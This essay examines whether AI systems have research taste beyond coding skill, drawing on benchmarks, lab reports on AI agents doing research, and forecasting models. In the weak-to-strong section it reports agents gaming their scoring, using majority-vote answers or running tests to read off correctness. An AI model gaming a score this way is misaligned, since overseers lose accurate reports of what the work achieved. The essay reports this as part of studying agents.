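# Research taste in AI systems, and why superhuman coding may not bring it

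## What research taste is and how it differs from implementation

Research taste is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from their results. Implementation, by contrast, is writing and debugging code and running experiments that someone has already specified. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, a study of the experiments that AI systems propose, traces the idea of taste to the mathematician Richard Hamming in 1986 and describes it as judgement, made before the outcomes are known, about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *Research Taste*, a reference page on LessWrong, a web forum that many AI safety researchers use, describes it more loosely as an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry.

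The distinction matters because AI agents (language models that act over many steps, for instance by writing and running code) now do much of the implementation in AI research, while people still set the agenda. Forecasts of AI progress depend on how long that division of labour lasts.

### One small project, from question to conclusion

A language model learns by predicting text, so its quality depends heavily on which text it is trained on. In a sample task from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI systems' judgement about experiments, the AI system must choose training text for a small language model. The pool holds about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of uncleaned web text in nine languages, with news articles alongside cookie notices, spam and near-empty pages. The training budget is 500 million tokens. The model has about 33.5 million parameters, which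 is tiny by current standards, and the score is its average error in predicting unseen text, with every language counting equally. This equal weighting makes the task difficult because the pool has about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu.

Someone first had to decide that this question was worth a team's time. They could have worked on the model's architecture instead, or guessed that data selection hardly matters at this size and moved on. Making that choice is the part of research taste called *problem selection*. In the sample task, the choice is made before the work begins, since the instructions specify both the question and the scoring method.

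The next step, *experiment design*, also requires taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's opening experiment is deliberately simple. It gives each language an equal share of the budget, about 55.5 million tokens, takes documents in the order they come, filters nothing, and trains with the default settings. Zulu and Basque have too little text to fill their shares, so the selection repeats them, Zulu more than four times over. The run isn't expected to score well, but it gives the team a baseline for judging whether a later change, such as a clever filter, helped. The plan also includes measuring the error in each language separately, which takes almost no extra work and will guide the next choice.

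Implementation comes next. Someone writes the code that reads the files, counts tokens, fills the shares and shuffles the documents, then launches the training script, fixes whatever breaks, checks that the finished model loads, and computes the scores. This work takes skill, and a bug can ruin the result, but it doesn't require a view about what the team should find out.

Jaffe and Sherburn's example stops at the first experiment, but we can extend it with an invented result. Suppose the error is much higher in Zulu than in German. The model may have read the same few Zulu pages too often, or those pages may be mostly junk. Or nothing may be wrong, because languages break into tokens differently and the two numbers may not be comparable. Choosing between these explanations is *interpretation*, which is also part of research taste, and it leads to designing another experiment. Filtering out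 the junk would leave less Zulu text and so cause more repetition, making the first two explanations harder to separate. A cleaner test would go through the unfiltered Zulu pages only once. If the error falls even though the model has seen less Zulu, the repetition was hurting it.

Interpretation also means deciding whether a difference is real, such as when a filter slightly lowers the average error. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

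The last judgement is *knowing when to abandon an approach*. If the team has tried three filters and can't distinguish any of their gains from noise, it can try a fourth or work on the mix of languages instead. The benchmark allows 40 hours on one graphics processor, so testing a fourth filter leaves less time for other ideas. Dropping the filters is a decision about which experiments to run within a fixed problem, whereas giving up on data selection altogether would be problem selection again.

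Jaffe and Sherburn had to define the boundary between taste and implementation exactly, because they split each project between two agents. The Researcher describes experiments and reads reports, and the Coder builds and runs the experiments. A monitoring model sends back any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions to carry it out. It would send back "Train on good Zulu pages", because deciding what counts as a good page is most of the research, but the Coder can decide how to read the files from disk. A second monitor rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next.

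### Which parts of taste different authors mean

Authors use "taste" for different subsets of these four abilities. Jaffe and Sherburn define it broadly but measure only what they call experimental taste, which is designing and interpreting experiments once the problem is fixed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also defines it broadly in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), as setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, taste includes choosing important problems, deciding whether to believe a result, and recognizing that an approach is leading nowhere. Baig, Joren and Benton use the word most narrowly in *TASTE* (2026), which tests whether models can pick the better of two written proposals for AI safety research.

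| | Problem selection | Experiment design | Interpretation | Abandoning an approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn, as defined | yes | yes | yes | not named |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, as measured | no | yes | yes | only within the set problem |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | yes | yes | yes | not named |
| Anthropic | yes | not named | yes | yes |
| Kanke | yes | yes | no | no |
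| Baig and colleagues | as written in a proposal | as written in a proposal | no | no |

The gap in Anthropic's row probably means little, because Anthropic was listing things that people still do better than Claude, and the same essay counts deciding which experiments to run as research rather than engineering. The gap in what Jaffe and Sherburn measure is more serious, because a model could beat human experts on their benchmark and still be unable to tell which problems are worth working on.

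### How researchers described their own work in 2024

The split between taste and implementation was familiar to AI researchers before agents could do much of either. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Four of them had helped develop large language models, at frontier companies or on leading open-source projects. The interviewees described research as a loop of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, alongside reading and communication. Owen uses "designing experiments" mostly to mean building them, including prototyping and debugging, which is implementation. Choosing what to test falls under "creating hypotheses", which Owen divides into high-level planning of directions and detailed planning of particular experiments.

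Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and hypotheses were extremely important to a project, yet their accounts suggest that these took little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging took up most of the hours. One participant called the choice of topic "such high leverage" because an uninteresting topic makes the rest of the project uninteresting too. Hours are therefore a poor measure of how much research an AI system has taken over, because it could do the work that fills most of them while people still make the decisions that determine a project's value.

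Research groups already divide this labour partly by seniority. Owen found that senior advisers did more of the high-level planning and their juniors did more of the detailed planning. Anthropic describes a similar division among its own staff. A new employee gets a task, such as repairing a broken export button. Someone with more experience gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

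All eight participants expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed widely about how far it would go. Two thought that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description, while another considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper bound. The two optimists were closer, though progress was faster than even they expected. About two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment. The sample was small and recruited by invitation, and Owen recorded how participants described their work but did not time it. Still, they all expected implementation to be automated first, and so far they have been right.

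One participant doubted that the two kinds of work can be separated so neatly. They argued that when a project is truly new, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision involved is part of doing the research well, because you need to remember those decisions when something goes wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of this claim by having one model play both roles, and found no measurable difference from splitting them. But their tasks have a clear score, and the objection was about work that nobody has done before.

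### Time horizon and verifiable reward

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the most widely used measure of what AI agents can do, the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50 per cent. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take such a person 12 hours, however long the model itself needs. Anthropic, drawing on METR's work, gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. These are software tasks with goals that somebody else has chosen. A longer horizon shows that a model can carry out longer pieces of work, which is useful for research, but it doesn't directly show that the model would choose the right work to do.

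Much of the recent gain in coding comes from *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. The result therefore depends on where the score comes from. A *verifiable reward* is a score that an automatic check can compute, such as whether a program passes its tests.

The error on unseen text in the data-selection project would work well as a verifiable reward, but no such check exists for whether the project was worth doing. Baig and colleagues give harder cases from AI safety, where some research tries to forecast risks from systems that do not exist yet, and some tries to detect deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends. They had to rely on the opinions of experienced researchers, who often disagree, to grade judgement about such work.

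### The superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from April 2025, applied the distinction between taste and implementation to forecasting. According to Epoch AI, the scenario extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate when AI systems would become "superhuman coders", the stage before they automate AI research as a whole. *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), defines both stages.

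A *superhuman coder* is an AI system that does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The company must also be able to use 5 per cent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human researchers. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same requirements for speed and numbers but does the whole job of the best human AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that the coder's tasks include implementing experiments "but not ideation/prioritization", so a system could qualify as a superhuman coder while people still chose every experiment it ran.

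The gap between the milestones is therefore partly a gap in taste, though not necessarily a wide one. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the first superhuman coder to have some taste already, in their middle case about as much as a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company's staff. The AI Futures Project's later model replaces the superhuman coder with the *automated coder*, a system that can take over all of an AI project's coding work, and tracks only one other skill, research taste. That model therefore defines the gap between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher as a gap in taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and taste as one skill, so its author offers it as a forecast of when the milestones arrive, not of how fast progress runs afterwards.

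Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated the odds of different paths from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. They gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher or very close to one, partly because people have a poor record of guessing which skills will prove hard for machines. They gave a 55 per cent chance that the missing skills would need new training environments, such as exercises in predicting an experiment's result before it runs. They gave a 30 per cent chance of a scientific obstacle that would require new methods, perhaps because research is so much harder to grade than code. These odds cover everything the coder lacks, including taste, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast rests largely on intuition. Later evidence bears on whether research taste comes with coding skill, follows later as models improve in general,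 or has to be trained separately.

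## What AI agents do in research today and what people still decide

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

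These numbers measure implementation, and they could be just as high if people had planned every experiment. We learn more from work in which the agent has to find its own method.

### Reaching goals that other people set

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. On the same task, Claude went from slightly below that level to far above it in under a year. The speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so Anthropic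 can't train its real models 52 times faster.

The test requires some experimental taste, since Claude has to guess which changes are worth timing. But running the code immediately shows whether each guess was right, and Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

Records of everyday work cover messier problems. Anthropic sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions by difficulty, and the hardest tier contains problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of these in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash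 and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

That is good experiment design and interpretation, but tens of thousands of crashing jobs were obviously worth investigating, so choosing the problem took no taste. In Anthropic's data, "open-ended" means that the engineer sets the goal but the method and the answer are open. The 76 per cent also depends on another Claude model's judgement of whether each session succeeded without corrections.

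Anthropic describes the same division of work. Its engineers still set the goal but no longer need to supply the method. It writes that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to use judgement in choosing goals, in both engineering and research, but it doesn't quantify those gaps.

### The weak-to-strong project

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a more ambitious trial, in which agents ran a research project from first hypotheses to final results. The project concerned a problem in AI safety: how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this with a stand-in. A weak model plays the part of the people and teaches a strong model by showing it what the weak model considers ideal answers. At worst, the strong model ends up no better than its teacher. Ideally, it makes good use of the flawed lessons and performs as well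 as it would have after training on correct answers. The score, called the *performance gap recovered*, places the result between those two points:

performance gap recovered = (strong model's score after weak teaching − teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score after training on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model could get 80 per cent. If the strong model gets 70 per cent after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

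Two human researchers first spent seven days refining four of the most promising methods from earlier work, using two small, openly available Qwen models. They recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings, storage for its code, and a server that returned a score for each idea. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, analysed the results and decided what to try next. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, they had recovered 97 per cent of the gap, for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, because two people can't work 800 hours in a week, but $18,000 is still a low price for that result.

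People chose the problem, deliberately picking one that suits automation, with a single objective measure of success, and they wrote the scoring. They also gave each copy of Claude a different and intentionally vague starting point, which is close to problem selection. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about giving some training examples more weight. When Anthropic left these hints out, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

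Claude made much less progress when Anthropic gave it more detailed instructions, which prescribed a workflow of proposing ideas, then planning, then coding. Without that workflow, Claude tested its ideas in small experiments before committing to large ones, as a good researcher would.

It is less clear whether the agents had discovered something general. They had developed their methods on chat tasks, so Anthropic tried the best two on mathematics and coding. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding, where its result was still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic then applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems on which it trains its commercial models, and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea, with a simple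 scoring method, so the failure may be weak evidence about the others. Still, Anthropic concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, a problem that a researcher with good taste would worry about before announcing a result.

Some agents also cheated. In a mathematics task, one skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to each problem, because that answer was usually right. In a coding task that asked the strong model to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against some tests and read off the result. Both tricks raise the score without showing how to supervise a stronger model. Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them, so people were still deciding which results counted.

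Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of taste by running many cheap experiments, since they could stumble on what a researcher with excellent judgement would have tried first. That is plausible for this project, where a server scored every idea, but much less so where each test needs an expensive training run or nobody knows how to score the result. Anthropic also expects the bottleneck in safety research to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them, which takes taste too.

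### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, reports that the company met the goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. The company says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

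Human direction is a large part of that definition. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish delegated tasks alone. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers may have learned over those months which tasks suit an agent, so the rise could partly reflect better human judgement about what to delegate.

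The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. So agents' abilities are uneven within implementation too, and they still lack some coding skills as well as taste.

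These rates are much lower than benchmark results would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons, which he estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the strict standard, which doesn't count a task as finished alone if the agent needed even one sentence of help. But the need for that help still matters, because real research tasks often have unstated aims, and an agent that can't work them out needs a person who can.

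OpenAI's researchers value their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to keep frontier agents. In interviews, though, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made output. OpenAI concluded that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

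### How much of the research agents lead, and how much faster it goes

Both companies have tried to measure how far agents have moved from coding into the rest of research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August 2026, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text agents produced.

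That fits with people being in charge of direction, but it is weak evidence because planning never fills many pages, just as it took up little of the time of the researchers Owen interviewed. The share would still be small if agents took over most of a laboratory's planning. OpenAI's direct statement about who sets priorities is better evidence.

The same difficulty affects Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings and weights tasks by human working time, so an afternoon spent choosing the year's main project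 counts for less than a week spent repairing a data pipeline.

Speed is even harder to estimate. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold increase would require Claude to be as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the speed. The post judges that very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a previous Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because of the sample size, the framing and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

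METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses.

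An acceleration of this size, if real, would not show that Claude has research taste, because research can speed up while people still choose every direction. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it can't show whether people or AI systems are choosing better directions than before.

### Who has the ideas

Agents can easily get too much credit for a discovery. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and behaviour, Anthropic says that some apparent discoveries came from the model carrying out an approach that a person had specified. The agent writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the finding, while the human contribution may be a single sentence in the prompt. Anyone who sees only the finished report can't tell where the idea came from.

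OpenAI's interviews covered where the ideas behind two of its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, interviewees credited people with the ideas that the company sampled. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. These are recollections about a sample of ideas, and "helped generate" could mean many things, but they are the best sign from inside a laboratory that agents have begun to contribute ideas as well as carry them out.

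Scientists elsewhere divide the work of coming up with ideas in a similar way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring broad directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Asking for suggestions takes little effort, and the scientist still chooses among them and may reject them all.

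A direct test would compare the model's choice with a person's. Anthropic made this comparison at points where its researchers had taken a wrong turn, but each investigation was already under way.

### Four thousand mathematics problems

In mathematics, a model can make progress on many problems when somebody else supplies them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. These corrections hardly change the overall result, which is that the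 model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems it received.

Proving a new result takes judgement, for instance about which line of attack to try first and when to drop it. But the model didn't have to come up with the problems or state them precisely enough for a proof to settle them. It also didn't have to choose which of the 4,000 deserved its effort, because OpenAI could run it on all of them. The 3,600 or so failures used some computing power but didn't make the 372 successes less valuable, whereas a mathematician can lose five years to the wrong problem.

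If OpenAI had asked the model to write its own list, a model with poor taste could have filled it with easy, pointless problems and solved most of them. Its success rate would then be higher than that of a model with excellent taste, which might choose a few deep problems and solve hardly any in the time available. To measure problem selection, we would need to know what the chosen problems were worth, how much work they took, and what the model could have worked on instead.

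Trying everything is also less practical in AI research than in mathematics. A failed proof uses only the model's running time, but testing an idea about how to train a large model can require training one. Anthropic already has to choose what to pursue, because its employees, working with highly capable models, now produce far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company has capacity for.

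## Why training on short tasks may not produce judgement about directions

Coding agents improved quickly because an automatic check could score their programs within minutes, millions of times over. But feedback on a choice of research direction is late, noisy and scarce. It doesn't cover the directions that nobody tried, and no program can compute it. These five premises make up the usual argument that an automated coder might arrive well before a system with research taste. The argument also assumes, often without stating it, that skill learned on short tasks doesn't carry over to choosing directions. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption, because the five premises hold up fairly well.

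### Late feedback

Human researchers face the same delay. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, a note of advice for researchers, points out that testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on their taste only a few times a year. A single experiment can produce a result within hours or days, so they have many more chances to learn experimental design.

A company can train a model on many projects at once, but this only partly makes up for the slow feedback from long projects. Suppose it has 1,000 training slots running in parallel for a year. If each attempt takes ten minutes to finish and score, one slot completes 52,560 attempts, and the company collects about 53 million scores. If each attempt takes three months, one slot completes four, and the company collects 4,000 scores, about 13,000 times fewer. These scores also arrive in only four rounds, so the model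 has three chances during the year to apply what it has learned.

Some research questions take less time to answer. In a July note on comparing the costs of human and AI research, METR (2026) says that a new pretraining method may not show its true effect on a frontier model until the company has spent millions of dollars on computing. But it expects other improvements, such as those to post-training or to the efficiency of running a finished model, to be cheap to check. Even for pretraining, researchers can try an idea in a small run first.

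In an April note on a public contest in model training, METR (2026) cites evidence that the biggest efficiency gains have come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Small training runs would understate the benefits of these innovations, so a model that learned its taste from small runs could come to prefer tricks that stop working on larger models.

### Noise and credit assignment

A good direction can fail because of a bug, and a poor one can pay off by luck. Suppose, again as an illustration, that projects in one direction succeed 10 per cent of the time and projects in another succeed 15 per cent of the time. The second direction is half as good again, which is a large advantage. The standard formula for the number of trials needed to tell two success rates apart is:

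trials per option = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The two success rates are p and q. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.15, the formula gives roughly 680 trials of each option. With rates of 10 and 90 per cent it gives about three, although it is crude for such small numbers and an exact test would need a few more. Many coding decisions are like the second case, because a correct fix nearly always passes its tests and a wrong one nearly always fails.

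The problems in the two illustrations compound each other. Telling a direction with a 10 per cent success rate from one with a 15 per cent rate takes about 1,360 projects in total, so 4,000 verdicts a year are enough for just under three such comparisons. The 53 million ten-minute verdicts would be enough for more than 38,000.

This illustration is too pessimistic because a model can pool evidence from many loosely similar decisions, as people do, instead of running a significance test on each pair of options. A graded outcome also carries more information than success or failure, which is why METR recommends continuous scores. But the illustration is too optimistic in another way, because nobody can run the same research direction 680 times under the same conditions.

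Noise can mislead a model even when feedback is quick. METR gave agents the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest from its April note to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but they had mistaken lucky runs for better methods. When METR measured their final versions again, it found no improvement over the starting code.

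Even when a project's result is clear, it can be hard to tell which earlier decisions caused it, a problem called *credit assignment*. A three-month project may involve hundreds of choices and end in one result. Reinforcement learning already has this problem on short tasks, where a model can write thousands of tokens before it receives a single pass or fail. In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns from every token of text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pretraining. Feedback would be even sparser on projects lasting months.

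### Few examples and missing alternatives

A researcher who learns four times a year whether a research direction worked will have 120 such results after a thirty-year career. A whole field has many more, but its written history is selective. The NanoGPT speedrun has an unusually complete history, with 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, each with its code and a description. As METR notes, even this history contains only the ideas that worked. Somebody learning from it would not see which plausible ideas others had already spent a month on without success.

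Judging a choice also requires some idea of what the alternative would have produced. This is easy for coding, because reinforcement learning compares many attempts at the same task. But a team that spends a quarter on data selection doesn't find out what it would have gained from a quarter on model architecture. Sometimes both outcomes are known, because rival groups chose different options or a team went back and tried the one it had passed over. Researchers can build tests and training data from these decision forks, but someone has to find them first.

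### No automatic check

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, finds that tests of idea generation have no clean source of right answers about whether an idea is novel or interesting. They rely instead on language models as judges, human ratings, or measures of how much an idea overlaps with published work. But a language model can reward an idea for sounding plausible, human raters disagree, and a silly idea may overlap with nothing because nobody thought it worth publishing. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) regard judging which untested ideas deserve attention as a harder bottleneck than mathematics and coding, where reinforcement learning has done so well.

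Still, some people acquire good taste without an automatic check, so neither the lack of one nor the length of the delay can be the whole explanation.

### Evaluation, exploration and plasticity

An essay from May 2026, which a mathematician and Anthropic Fellow wrote with Claude Opus 4.7, tries to explain what else is missing. It starts from the failure of a common prediction, made around 2024, that reinforcement learning would slow down as tasks grew longer because the reward would come longer after the actions that earned it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason at length from one simple rule-based reward. Its answers grew from a few hundred tokens to ten thousand while its scores on a mathematics competition rose.

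The essay's explanation is that "horizon length" was a proxy for three separate factors. One is a *learned evaluator*, the model's sense of whether a partial attempt is going well. Training improves this sense, and the outside reward only has to keep it roughly accurate. If that is right, a noisy or incomplete check of research directions could still be useful.

Another factor is *exploration*, how a model searches for options before it gets any feedback. In mathematics and coding, it can test its steps as it goes, such as by trying a conjecture on an example. New areas of research often require new concepts, whose value becomes clear only in hindsight. The last factor is *plasticity*, the degree to which later training can still change what earlier training formed.

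The essay argues from these factors that training shapes the decisions the learner itself made. What it learns therefore depends on its agency, meaning how much control it has over what it does before the feedback comes. A child who chooses, designs and carries out a science project learns something about choosing projects, while a child who receives a finished plan learns only to execute it. During pretraining, language models predict other people's text and have no say in what comes next. The essay therefore predicts that further reinforcement learning of the usual kind will improve execution without producing original judgement, and it recommends letting models direct their own learning from as early as possible.

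There is good evidence for the first part of this account, since R1-Zero did learn from a distant reward. The claim about agency is much more speculative because it relies on analogies, including an experiment with two kittens. One kitten walked around a chamber while the other rode through the same scenery in a gondola, and only the one that walked developed normal coordination of sight and movement. We can't infer from this whether a language model can learn to choose research problems by reading about other people's choices.

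The claim about plasticity is even weaker. It depends on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the conjecture that training mostly selects circuits already present in a network's random starting state. If so, later training could hardly restore anything that pretraining had eliminated. But the essay also claims that models develop entirely new circuits after pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Most importantly, the essay doesn't compare models that chose their own problems with models that were given them, which is the only way to test the claim.

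### Low and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, approach the question from the results of research and leave the training aside. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. An agent picks faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. Low apples are shallow optimisations, such as tuning a setting or installing a faster library, and high ones are deep optimisations, which take theoretical insight or an idea carried over from another field. In their equation:

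apples remaining = λ × e^−(h + a) + (1 − λ) × e^−h

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach. People's search effort is h and agents' is a. Each equals the money spent multiplied by the rate at which that money yields apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples. Each $1,000 adds 0.1 to h if spent on people and 1 to a if spent on agents, so agents search ten times as fast for the same money.

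| Money spent | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, people only |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 43% | 74% |
| $6,000 | 40% | 55% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 37% |

Agents are far ahead at first, but doubling their budget from $3,000 to $6,000 achieves almost nothing, and people overtake them at just over $9,000. The best plan is to spend about $2,600 on agents and the rest on people. With a budget of $10,000, this leaves only 21 per cent of the apples unpicked. Each new generation of agents can reach a little higher, so the model implies a jump in progress with each release, followed by a return to human work. Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining research to have many high apples, because finding out whether a change works at scale is so expensive.

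Much of what agents have found looks easy to find. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by about 11 per cent. These were real improvements, but most adjusted constants, and some only changed the random seed. Cunningham and Shetty also quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who finds AI tools good at clearing the easiest of a long list of problems but really bad at identifying which intermediate stages to focus on first. Choosing those stages is a large part of directing research.

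METR used the model to define a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which people and agents make equal progress. It interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun and estimated that each further 1 per cent of speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then spent more than $10,000 on agents and found that their horizons were between zero and $3,000. The best performers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real gains and then levelled off. The contest's maintainer praised one clever low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 and called most of the others parameter tweaking, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

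That is the pattern Cunningham and Shetty predicted, but it doesn't establish that agents lack taste. They define a low apple as whatever an agent finds easy, so their model can't explain why the others are hard. The cause could be missing taste, limited working time or a badly designed set-up. METR thinks its own set-up was inefficient, though it doubts a better one would have raised the final speed. Cunningham and Shetty's model also leaves out people's ability to direct their search, which is close to taste itself. And it allows an agent's reach to grow until it covers the whole tree.

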